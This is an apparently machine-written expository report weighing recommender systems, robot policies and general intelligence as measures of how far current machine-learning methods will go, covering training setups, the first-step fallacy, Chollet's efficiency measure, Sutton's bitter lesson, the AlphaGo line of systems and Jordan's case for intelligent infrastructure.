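# Recommender systems, robots or general intelligence: which best shows how far current machine learning methods will go

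## What the question asks, and how the three kinds of system learn

Machine learning is the practice of getting a computer program to perform a task by fitting it to data, instead of writing the rules by hand. Large neural networks, trained by gradient descent on a great deal of data and often refined with reinforcement learning, now dominate the field, and they are what this report means by "current methods". A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, billions of them in larger networks. Gradient descent calculates, for a batch of examples, which small change to each number would reduce the error, makes the changes, and moves on to the next batch. In reinforcement learning, the program makes attempts without a right answer to copy, a reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

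Researchers disagree widely about how far these methods will go, partly because they have different tasks in mind. Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, gave his view around 2020 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Michael I. Jordan*. He pointed to the success of services such as Amazon, whose recommendations had led him to books he would never have thought of. He said the goal was "really good working systems at planetary scale", and he put the dream of human-like thought in a computer "500 years from now". Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI, appeared in a June 2025 video that the investment firm Sequoia Capital titled "The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made". In the transcript, *OpenAI's former Head of Research, Bob McGrew* (2025), he describes how language models give robots a head start on generic tasks. Because Jordan has recommenders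 in mind and McGrew has general intelligence in mind, much of the evidence for one view is irrelevant to the other.

Much of this disagreement is about words, but not all of it. Jordan also said that deep understanding of language was not going to happen, and five years of language model development separate the two recordings. The verbal part has a precedent. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, retells how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap dealt with a long quarrel over "probability". Carnap found that the parties were defining two different things, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the frequency of an event in the long run, and that each was faulting the other for failing to define something it had never meant to define. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) similarly attributes much of the confusion over whether artificial general intelligence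 (AGI) is near, possible or already here to people using different definitions without saying so.

### Narrow and general

A narrow system is built and trained for one task or one family of tasks. General intelligence, or AGI, here means the ability to do, or learn to do, most of the intellectual tasks people can do. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three companies' definitions. OpenAI's requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work, Google's requires them to be at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's requires them to match people at all tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a more specific standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

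Whether folding laundry counts also depends on the definition. If general intelligence means doing "all tasks", the goal includes a robot that can do that. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that under the Levels of AGI scheme, which Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, physical ability adds to a system's generality but isn't required. The same survey reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general" and propose five degrees of generality instead. Their objection seems right for systems that do many things unevenly, though the two categories are enough to distinguish a feed ranker from a chatbot.

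*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises the whole family of definitions. It argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, so a standard modelled on people cannot measure generality, and that a theorem of Wolpert and Macready rules out any single learning algorithm that is best for every problem. This is a fair objection to the word "general", but it matters little here because the question concerns the tasks people do, not every possible task.

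### A recommender learns from logged clicks

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that orders posts for LinkedIn's 1.2 billion members. When a member opens the feed, other software gathers hundreds of candidate posts. For each post, the system's neural network estimates the probability of several actions: lingering on it, liking it, commenting on it and sharing it. The post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, and the feed shows posts roughly in order of score.

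As the member scrolls, each post shown becomes a training example, and what the member does with it becomes the label, so nobody has to write down a correct answer. If *p* is the predicted probability of an action and *y* is 1 when the action happened and 0 when it did not, the error is −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]. For a post that the member ignored, a prediction of 0.9 gives an error of 2.30, and a prediction of 0.1 gives 0.11. Gradient descent lowers the average error over the logged examples.

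This kind of data is so plentiful that LinkedIn discards most of it, keeping only one in ten of the posts that drew no click. *Recurrent Preference Memory for Efficient Long-Sequence Generative Recommendation* (2026) uses logs from a short-video platform with about 500 million users, which recorded more than 500 billion interactions in some six weeks, or roughly 11 billion a day. Feedback also arrives quickly. LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily. *TAGR* (2026) describes an advertising system that serves live streams to over 400 million people a day on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou and trains continually on reactions as they arrive.

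A recommender system's error wastes only a moment of someone's attention, but it still matters. The system's log holds reactions only to items that some earlier version showed, so reactions to other items are missing. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports that trying out uncertain choices on live users noticeably hurts performance, and its system estimates each ad's value separately to make up for the missing reactions.

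### A robot policy learns from demonstrations and trial

A robot policy, the learned function that turns camera images and sensor readings into movements, has no such log to start from, so someone has to make the data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) shows the usual stages clearly, using two-armed robots on five tabletop tasks that include folding a T-shirt, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. It starts from π0, an existing network that takes in camera views, joint positions and a written instruction and outputs a short sequence of movements.

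1. People demonstrate the task, and training fits the network to their movements. The mean success rate over the five tasks after this stage was 36.3%. The trouble with pure imitation is that a small slip takes the arm into a position that no demonstration covers, where the next slip is likelier.
2. The robots attempt the task while people watch and take control when things go wrong. These corrections cover just the positions that the demonstrations missed, and they raised the mean to 81.0%.
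3. The robots practise without corrections. A person only marks each attempt as a success or a failure and resets the scene. Training copies movements from the successes. For every failure, software takes up to three seconds of images from shortly before the end, looks for similar moments in successful attempts, and gives those moments more weight. The mean rose to 97.3%.

The figures come from 120 trials per policy and task, on two robots that had contributed no training data. But these were the same model as the robots that had, and each task had its own policy, so the result shows how reliable the policies were, not how widely they would work. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) had judged some months earlier that the most capable policies fell well short of human reliability and covered only a small fraction of the behaviours a general-purpose robot would need.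 The fleet result weakens the claim about reliability for five tasks, but not the claim about the range of behaviours.

A robot gets feedback once per attempt, after about 40 seconds for the T-shirt and two to three minutes for the phone box. If 96 robots, the largest fleet in the experiment, packed boxes day and night with no pause for resets, at two and a half minutes each, they would finish about 55,000 attempts a day, compared with the video platform's 11 billion interactions. This somewhat understates the robots' data, since each attempt contains thousands of camera frames. Counting frames instead of attempts shrinks the gap from a factor of 200,000 to about 40, but frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, and the robot still gets feedback only once per attempt.

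Robots' errors also take more work to recover from, because a person has to reset the scene. Hardware fails too, and in the 96-robot run some local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average. Simulation avoids some of this work. *KnowDemo* (2026) turns videos of people into simulated demonstrations and trains policies on those alone. The policies succeeded in 50–70% of real trials, with 20 trials per task. They failed when something blocked the view of an object or when the furniture was far from its simulated positions.

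### A language model learns from text, then from reward

Training a large language model starts with text that people have written, such as web pages, books and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that comes next in the text. If the text continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.6 has an error of 0.51, and one that gave it 0.01 has an error of 4.6. A page of a thousand tokens yields about a thousand examples without any labelling, and feedback is immediate because the next token is already on the page.

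A model with only this training continues text and makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it on examples of good responses, and after that by reinforcement learning. The reward may come from a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of an attempt, which may be seconds or hours after it began. A wrong attempt in a well-sealed training environment wastes computation but does little other harm.

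Trial and error is this easy only when a computer can check the results. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside organisations doing real work. Data then accumulates only as fast as the work gets done, and people may not want to be experimented on while the system makes beginner's mistakes. A language model that has to learn this way does so under conditions much closer to a robot's.

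The three kinds of system use fairly similar networks. LinkedIn's ranker is a decoder-only transformer, the same general design that most language models use, but it processes posts and a member's actions instead of words. π0 processes images and language and generates movements. The three differ mostly in where their data comes from, how soon feedback arrives, and how serious a mistake is.

### Why the same error rate means different things

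A recommender can be wrong about most of what it shows and still be useful, because the reader skips the posts that don't interest them. If each post has a one-in-ten chance of interesting the reader, independently of the others, a screenful of 20 contains at least one interesting post with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

A robot has to get every step of a job right to finish it. If it succeeds at 99% of its steps, it finishes a 100-step job with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To finish 90% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99.9% per step. A tenfold cut in the error rate therefore turns a robot that usually fails into one that usually works, though the change would barely show on a chart of per-step accuracy. The robotics company Physical Intelligence says that with demonstrations alone, it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half of the time, but very hard to get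 it to succeed every time.

The phone-packing task in *Learning from Fleet Experience* allows a rough check. It has six stages: placing five objects and closing a lid. Overall success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with the robots' own practice. If the stages are independent, success per stage rose from about 96.2% to 99.7%. They probably are not, since a badly placed charger can get in the way of the phone. If the robot that succeeds at 99% of steps could also repair half of its slips before they did damage, its chance of finishing the 100 steps would rise from 37% to about 61%.

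This arithmetic also applies to a language model that carries out a long series of actions on a computer, but hardly at all to one that drafts three opening lines for a person to choose from. Mistakes in recommendations can also be serious. Jordan admires Amazon's book suggestions but says he would not trust a neural network's output on whether he was about to have a heart attack.

### Three meanings of "the right measure"

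Someone who calls a task the right measure of how far the methods will go may mean that it is the task they want done. A score on that task then needs no further defence. For example, someone who wants a system to fold laundry should count how much laundry it folds. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes more abstract tests of cognitive ability, but says they are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will be doing.

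They may instead mean an indicator, a measure that changes with progress toward another goal. Burnell and colleagues are trying to build one. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and propose comparing systems on unpublished tasks with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They assume that a system with a marked weakness in any one faculty will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. An indicator becomes misleading when it no longer changes with progress toward the goal. Fletcher and Khan point out that Google's search engine has been better than any single person at recalling facts for a decade or more, yet nobody calls it AGI. Clicks have the same weakness in recommendation, where they are used as a measure of what a reader values. Jordan thinks that making money from click-through is the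 core problem of platforms that depend on advertising.

The third meaning is a base for extrapolation, a task with a record regular enough to project forward. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate error to size and data, are the best-known attempt. The standard worry is that any curve which eventually levels off looks exponential at first, as an anonymous computational neuroscientist remarks in *Interview with cvgig* (2022). For example, the logistic curve L/(1 + e^(−kt)) levels off at L, while the exponential L·e^(kt) never does, yet the two differ by only about 1% when the logistic curve has reached 1% of L. By the time the logistic curve reaches half of L, the exponential is twice as high. Early data therefore gives a good estimate of the growth rate but almost no information about the ceiling.

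A task can be a good goal but a poor indicator of how far current methods will go, or the reverse. A recommender's billions of daily outcomes produce excellent performance curves, but these may measure only how well it predicts clicks. Robot work is clearly a worthwhile goal but an ambiguous indicator, because a low success rate could reflect either weak methods or scarce data. General intelligence is the goal many people care about most, but it is hard to extrapolate from while there is no agreement on how to score it.

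Several kinds of evidence bear on these matters, each suited to different questions. Argument can show that an inference from narrow success to general ability is invalid, or what extra premise it needs, but not whether that premise is true. Establishing cause and effect requires controlled experiments that change a model's size or training data mix and hold the rest fixed, and their results are established only for the range tested. Statistics across many benchmarks can show whether abilities rise together, but not why. Tests built around unfamiliar problems come closest to measuring generality directly, provided that nobody has trained for them. Deployed systems show what happens when errors have real consequences, but companies choose where to deploy them and what to publish. Surveys record what informed people expect, and are about as reliable as those people's past forecasts.

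## Arguments over whether narrow successes add up to general intelligence

The oldest objection to treating a narrow success as general progress comes from machine translation. In the early 1950s, researchers got computers to look up words and word groups in a mechanical dictionary, and this quick progress persuaded many of them that they would soon have a working translator. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician and one of the field's pioneers, later called this an illusion. In a passage quoted in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), he explains that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the few left were very hard. His *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959) called fully automatic, high-quality translation an unreasonable aim.

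Some of Bar-Hillel's colleagues hoped that a program could learn to translate by working out a grammar from texts. In *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) responded by examining what a well-known checkers program had learned. Its inventor had given it the definition of a legal move and a good set of strategies, so training only had to re-rank the strategies. The program never added a strategy or discovered a rule, but a translation program would have to discover the rules of a grammar. Bar-Hillel saw no serious basis for extrapolating to translation from checkers, or from perceptrons, the simple early neural networks that learned to recognise patterns.

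### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus found that game playing, problem solving and pattern recognition had each seen a dramatic early success, then unexpected difficulties. He later called the underlying mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists it first among four fallacies that she thinks make people overconfident about AI. She quotes Dreyfus's definition of it as the belief that AI lies at the far end of a continuum and that researchers have been "inching along" it since their first programs, so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. She also repeats a comparison by his brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Her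 examples of supposed first steps are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

Written out, the reasoning that these critics attack goes like this:

1. A program now does a narrow task that used to need human intelligence.
2. All such tasks lie along one path, with general intelligence at the end of it.
3. So the program has brought the field closer to general intelligence, and more work of the same kind will get there.

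The argument depends mostly on step 2, which the program's success does not support. Later problems may be much harder than earlier ones, as Bar-Hillel thought they were in translation. Suppose a goal consists of 100 problems, each needing 10% more effort than the one before, and researchers start with the easiest. When they have solved 50, they have done less than 1% of the work. Progress may also stop altogether, as the monkey's does at the top of the tree.

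This shows that early success guarantees nothing, but it can still be evidence. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more likely the success is if current methods can reach general intelligence than if they can't. Suppose someone gives the methods a 20% chance of getting there. If a success had a 90% chance of happening if they can and a 60% chance if they can't, seeing it should raise that estimate to about 27%. If the 60% were only 10%, the same success should raise the estimate to about 69%. A chess victory resembles the 60% case, because a program that can do nothing else can win at chess. Arguments about a new result would be more productive if people debated how likely that result was without general ability.

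Bar-Hillel's own examples show that identifying the fallacy says little about what machines will later achieve. The perceptron was a crude ancestor of the deep neural networks that now do machine translation, and Mitchell lists translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that have proved relatively easy for machines. Bar-Hillel was right that nobody in 1962 had grounds for the extrapolation, but he also predicted that learning machines, on any principle then known, would not improve translation by much. His defenders can point out that the training methods, data and computers that made the difference came later, but then his prediction was only about the machines of his day. In *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1971) still considered it a dead end to aim for the level of a good human translator, but he admitted that he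 had used "high quality" in too absolute a sense, since a translation may be good enough for one user and useless to another.

### Whether GPT-3 belongs with Deep Blue

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to one of Mitchell's examples. In a comment under Eevee's forum post *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which shares her paper, he wrote that it seemed misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, given the importance of few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples. A user might type three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, and the model translates it without any change to its parameters. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern discusses this behaviour as learning to learn in *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), and thinks that the standard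 benchmark graphs poorly convey the variety of things GPT-3 could do.

Few-shot learning gives some support to the idea of a shared path between tasks, which Deep Blue could not. IBM's engineers worked for years on chess and produced a system that could only play chess. When a system does hundreds of things its developers never worked on, task-specific engineering can't explain the success. The support is limited, though, because web text already contains many word lists, translations and worked problems. Mitchell's paper describes how networks learn shortcuts, statistical associations that produce right answers for the wrong reasons, and she considers common sense the obstacle that the supposed continuum from narrow to general intelligence leaves out. Ngo agreed with part of her case, and thought people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game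 StarCraft, and tasks with little.

A forum article, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, suggests that if human-level generality is 100%, chess is about 0.001% and GPT-3 about 1%. Measured in orders of magnitude, GPT-3 is then closer to a person than to a chess program. On an ordinary scale, it is about one point from chess and 99 points from a person. The article gives no reason for counting in orders of magnitude. It still agrees with Mitchell that people think advances are less narrow than they are.

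The word "continuum" also covers two separate claims. One is that generality comes in degrees and is not a property that a system either has or lacks, as *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) argues. The other is that getting better at a narrow task makes a system more general. Someone can accept the first claim and still think that a stronger chess program is no more general than a weaker one.

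### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave the most developed argument for separating narrow success from general intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by adding training data. He imagines a program that stores situations with the right responses and answers any new situation with the response to the most similar old one. With unlimited data, such as from a video game that a computer can play endlessly, the program could "solve" the game, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike those in its data.

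Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but only in a restricted version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it. In people, skill is a good sign of general ability, because nobody is born knowing chess and anyone who plays it well must have learned it. Chollet argues that this inference depends on how people acquire skills, and that programs acquire them differently.

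He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In outline, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a chosen set of tasks, with more weight on tasks that matter more. The terms below the line measure information about the task's solution, where the solution means the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of the solution that the system has before training. Experience is the relevant new information that arrives during training, on the same scale, and a slow learner that needs to meet the same information many times has it counted each time. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing after combining the system's starting state with the simplest program that does perfectly on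 the training examples. If the test only repeats the training, the difficulty is zero, and even perfect skill contributes nothing.

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar board game and both reach a skill of 0.8, with priors of 0.1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.5. Chollet's measure multiplies skill by generalization difficulty, then divides by the sum of priors and experience. System A needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.0. System B needs experience of 3.9, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 4.0 = 0.1, a tenth of A's score, although the two would tie in a tournament. B's developers could give it a strategy manual to reduce the number of games it needed, but a manual containing half of the solution would raise the priors to at least 0.5 and leave at most 0.5 to generalize. B's score then could not exceed 0.8, even if it needed no practice.

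Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that does a job. The formula works better as a guide to designing tests, and Chollet's own ARC puzzles are an attempt at such a test. The result also depends on which tasks are included and how much each counts. Chollet says he is not offering the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, takes the sensible middle position that intelligence probably doesn't reduce to efficient learning, but that it is hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of it.

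Applying the formula to language models shows the disagreement with Ngo. GPT-3 looks extremely efficient because it needs only three examples to pick up a task, but it was first trained on a large part of the web. Whether that training counts as priors or as experience, it belongs in the formula's denominator, but only to the extent that the information is relevant to the task. The score is low if the web text contained the solution, because few-shot learning is then mostly recall, but it may be high if the text contained only loosely related material. The same behaviour can therefore be impressive or trivial depending on the training data, which outsiders usually can't check.

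A more recent forum essay, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), bases its forecast on the efficiency argument. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, first imitated human games and then played against itself for 60,000 years of game time. The essay generously allows a human professional 23 years of practice and concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. By Chollet's standard, this comparison is incomplete because it ignores what a person already knows about objects, maps, armies and opponents before starting StarCraft. The gap in learning efficiency is probably still large, but the 2,500 figure compares only practice time.

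### Ways in which narrow work could accumulate

Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. His objection would matter less in practice if developers had the resources to build a system for nearly every skill people want. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a future somewhat like this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects general capability to arrive as a growing collection of AI services, each doing a bounded job such as translating documents or designing circuits, with no single service needing to be general. AI can increasingly develop new services too, so the collection can expand to cover tasks that nobody planned for.

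Drexler's picture is compatible with Chollet's definition if the definition is used to score the efficiency of the whole development process, rather than of each service. Chollet says that the intelligence behind a hand-written chess program belongs to the engineers who wrote it, so if software takes over their work, the intelligence should be attributed to the development process. If each new service takes a team a year and a million labelled examples, the collection will cover only tasks that are common and stable enough to justify that effort. If a new service takes an afternoon and ten examples, the collection as a whole learns new tasks quickly, even though each service is narrow.

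Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, thinks that narrow successes add up by contributing general methods. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he describes a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computation then overtook them. He names two such methods, search and learning, which keep improving as computation grows. In his view, a chess program can be a dead end, but the research behind it is still progress if it shows that a general method works.

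Sutton and Chollet therefore disagree about what researchers should do. Chollet recommends building some basic human knowledge into general systems, namely that objects persist and that agents have goals, along with elementary arithmetic and geometry. Sutton's history suggests that such additions help at first and get in the way later. But in his cases, programs had either exact rules to search or a great deal of recorded data, so they are weaker evidence about tasks with neither. His argument also depends on computation continuing to grow. The 2025 essay cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning of language models by as much again as developers already had would take five times the world's yearly electricity generation. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to scale up one training method unchanged, but less so for Sutton, whose lesson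 allows for new general methods that use computation better.

Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) distinguishes a task-based route from a generalization-based one, which helps to sort these views. On the task-based route, developers train systems on each task they want done. On the generalization-based route, they train a system on something broad and rely on it to pick up new tasks with little or no further training, roughly as people use abilities that evolved in prehistory to do modern jobs. Ngo expects the task-based route to work where data is plentiful, but doubts it will work for jobs like running a company, where one attempt takes years and nobody can collect millions of them. LinkedIn's feed ranker is a clear product of the task-based route, and GPT-3 is a clear product of the generalization-based route. The π0 robot network combines the two, since developers start with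 broad training and then add demonstrations of each task.

The first-step fallacy is a much stronger objection to some of these views than to others. Someone who extrapolates from success on one task to general intelligence commits it outright. Drexler's argument doesn't require any single service to lead to general intelligence, but it does require new services to get cheaper. Sutton's argument requires the same methods to keep working in new areas, and chess and Go provide the longest record of whether they do.

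### Chess and Go as a test

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Hubert Dreyfus compared this prediction with the programs of the time. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice took 35 moves to beat the program that Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, and by Dreyfus's account no program could play even amateur chess in 1965. He took the lack of progress in chess and elsewhere as a sign that people process information in ways that digital computers cannot. Seymour Papert of MIT replied in 1968 with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which includes a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess" and, within it, a subsection headed "Nor Can Dreyfus", written after an MIT program beat Dreyfus at chess in 1967.

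Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. It examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them with a function that its engineers had tuned with the help of chess masters. Simon and Dreyfus had both extrapolated from too little evidence, Simon from a few early successes and Dreyfus from a few years of stagnation. Chess needed much more computation than Simon expected, but it didn't need the human faculties that Dreyfus thought machines lacked.

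Newell hoped that work on chess would produce more than a champion. According to Chollet, he expected that a chess program would need planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, because human players do. Chollet concludes that Deep Blue's builders learned how to build a chess program, and that neither this knowledge nor the program could be applied to anything except similar board games. He is right about the program. Its method of searching ahead through possible moves is useful in many problems, but researchers knew that long before Deep Blue, and what was new in the machine was mostly specific to chess.

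Go went differently. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, began with records of human games. One neural network learned from them to propose moves, another learned to estimate who would win, and a search used both to look ahead. Self-play then improved the result. DeepMind simplified the design three times after that:

- AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It began with random play and a single network. Looking ahead gives better moves than the network proposes by itself, so training taught the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict the winner, and the improved network then made the next search better. After three days it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee.
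- AlphaZero (2017) applied this procedure to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, given only the rules of each.
- MuZero (2019) planned ahead without being told the rules. It learned to predict the consequences of moves that mattered for choosing well. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and also learned 57 Atari video games.

DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and a network that plays Go at a superhuman level can't make a sensible move in chess. But the method carried over at each of these steps and needed less human input each time. DeepMind first removed the human games, then the design specific to Go, and then the rules used for planning. This is a real difference from Deep Blue, and it fits Sutton's account well.

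Chollet wrote in early November 2019 that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no application outside board games. MuZero's Atari results appeared two weeks later, and DeepMind has since extended the method to mathematics. AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a game and found some that were previously unknown. AlphaProof (2024) used a procedure based on AlphaZero's to prove competition mathematics problems in a formal language that lets software check every step.

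The review of Mitchell's paper explains why this went so fast by comparing chess to a set of hard problems in computer science, where a fast solution to one gives a fast solution to all the others. On this view, solving chess solved a class of tasks that yield to tree search. That seems about right, but the class is limited. In all of these successes, a computer can make millions of attempts quickly and score each one by an exact rule. A robot folding a shirt has to wait for someone to reset the scene, and a recommender has no exact rule for whether a post was worth reading. AlphaGo and its successors are therefore strong evidence about tasks where attempts are quick and easy to check, but weak evidence about other tasks.

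Mathematics shows that the class of problems like chess and Go may be larger than it first looks. In his reply to Mitchell, Ngo suggested that if chess and Go turned out to be easy, people should be open to the possibility that mathematics and physics are too. Bill Benzon answered in the same thread that the games are finite, with a fixed board and a limited number of moves, while mathematics is open-ended. AlphaProof's results support Ngo on this point. Proofs can be of any length, but the method worked because a computer can check them. People had, however, chosen the problems and translated them into a formal language.

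AlphaGo Zero also restarted a debate, begun in 2008, between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, and the economist Robin Hanson over whether advanced AI would come from a few powerful ideas or from a slow accumulation of knowledge and specialised parts. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for powerful ideas, because it discarded everything people had learned about Go over the centuries, had a simpler design than its predecessor, and played better. Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that computer science has long had simple, general tools with superhuman results, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and that together they had not come close to human-level AI. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but doubted that it was close to the last one needed.

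Yudkowsky was right about Go, where a simple learning procedure did replace a large body of human knowledge. But the success of one tool at one game is almost no evidence of how many tools general intelligence would take, so Hanson had the stronger argument on the wider question. Language models have since supported part of each view. A single, fairly simple design handles an enormous range of tasks, much as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But it does so by absorbing a large share of what people have written, and Hanson thought accumulated knowledge of that kind mattered most.

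### Observations that would separate these views

If Drexler is right that narrow services accumulate into general capability, each additional task should require less human labour and new data as the collection grows. If the thousandth service requires as much of both as the tenth, the collection is growing without making new services easier to add. A fair test would need a list of tasks fixed in advance, because developers naturally choose the easiest remaining task next. If easy tasks keep turning up, the labour and data required can fall for a while even when nothing is accumulating.

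To test the generalization-based route, researchers can measure how many examples a system needs to learn a kind of task left out of its training, and whether this number falls as the broad training grows. A steady fall would be good evidence that narrow successes lead toward general intelligence, an assumption that critics call the first-step fallacy. If the number stayed flat while scores on familiar tasks rose, Chollet's diagnosis that the skill comes from training data rather than an ability to generalize would look correct. It is hard to ensure that training on web text left a task out, but easier with newly invented puzzles.

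Researchers could also change a task after training. The 2025 essay points out that StarCraft players keep inventing new strategies, and that AlphaStar did not go on learning from its opponents. A fair comparison would give a person and a system the same altered rules and measure how much practice each needs to regain its former skill. This avoids most of the dispute over how to count a person's earlier experience, because both start out skilled.

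Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Sutton is mainly about what people must supply when a method moves to a new domain: a simulator, a scoring rule, examples, or a purpose-built component. This list got shorter from AlphaGo to MuZero. A few general methods may be enough if it also gets shorter for jobs without exact scoring, such as managing a project or caring for a patient, but if each such job needs its own invention, Hanson's picture of many tools is better.

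Few people in these debates have given numerical forecasts. In the thread where Ngo replied to Mitchell, a commenter called lukeprog complained that he couldn't tell whether sceptics such as Mitchell expected general AI earlier or later than the people who had published forecasts. Simon's chess prediction was wrong by thirty years, but because it included a date, Dreyfus could compare it with the programs of 1965.

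## The case for recommenders, for robots and for general intelligence as the measure

Chess turned out to be a poor measure of progress, and researchers still disagree about what to use instead. Michael I. Jordan would judge the field by working systems that serve very large numbers of people, and he often cites recommenders as an example. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun point to physical skills that every child has. OpenAI and Google DeepMind aim at general intelligence.

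### Recommenders and the systems around them

Jordan made his case in "Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", a 2018 essay that the Harvard Data Science Review published in 2019. He calls the old project of building a machine that thinks like a person "human-imitative AI". He contrasts it with tools that extend what people can do, such as search engines, and with "intelligent infrastructure", the networks of data, computers and physical things that keep transport, medicine or commerce running. A recommender is a small part of such infrastructure. Jordan argues mainly that imitating human intelligence is neither sufficient nor necessary for building these systems.

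The essay's opening story supports the "not sufficient" half. An ultrasound of Jordan's unborn daughter showed white spots near the heart, and a geneticist put the risk of Down syndrome at one in 20. The test to confirm it had about a one in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan found that the study behind the warning was a decade old and had used a lower-resolution machine, so he suspected the newer machine was picking up noise. The couple refused the test, and the baby was healthy. A computer that imitated the geneticist perfectly would have given the same bad advice. The hospital needed a system that tracked where its medical knowledge came from and whether it still applied.

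Jordan supports the "not necessary" half of his claim with the history of engineering. Civil engineers didn't start by trying to build an artificial bricklayer, and nobody built an artificial chemist to learn how to design a chemical factory. He also often points out that restaurants all over a city have the ingredients they need every day, although no single mind plans the deliveries. He considers the market that supplies them intelligent because it adapts and keeps working in bad weather.

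The history shows that imitation isn't necessary, but it can't show that imitation would be insufficient, because nobody in 1900 could build an artificial chemist and see what it would do. The ultrasound story doesn't show that either. A machine that matched the geneticist would have failed, but one that matched Jordan would have asked about the pixels. If general intelligence means doing most of what people can do, it includes the work of the statisticians and engineers who build infrastructure.

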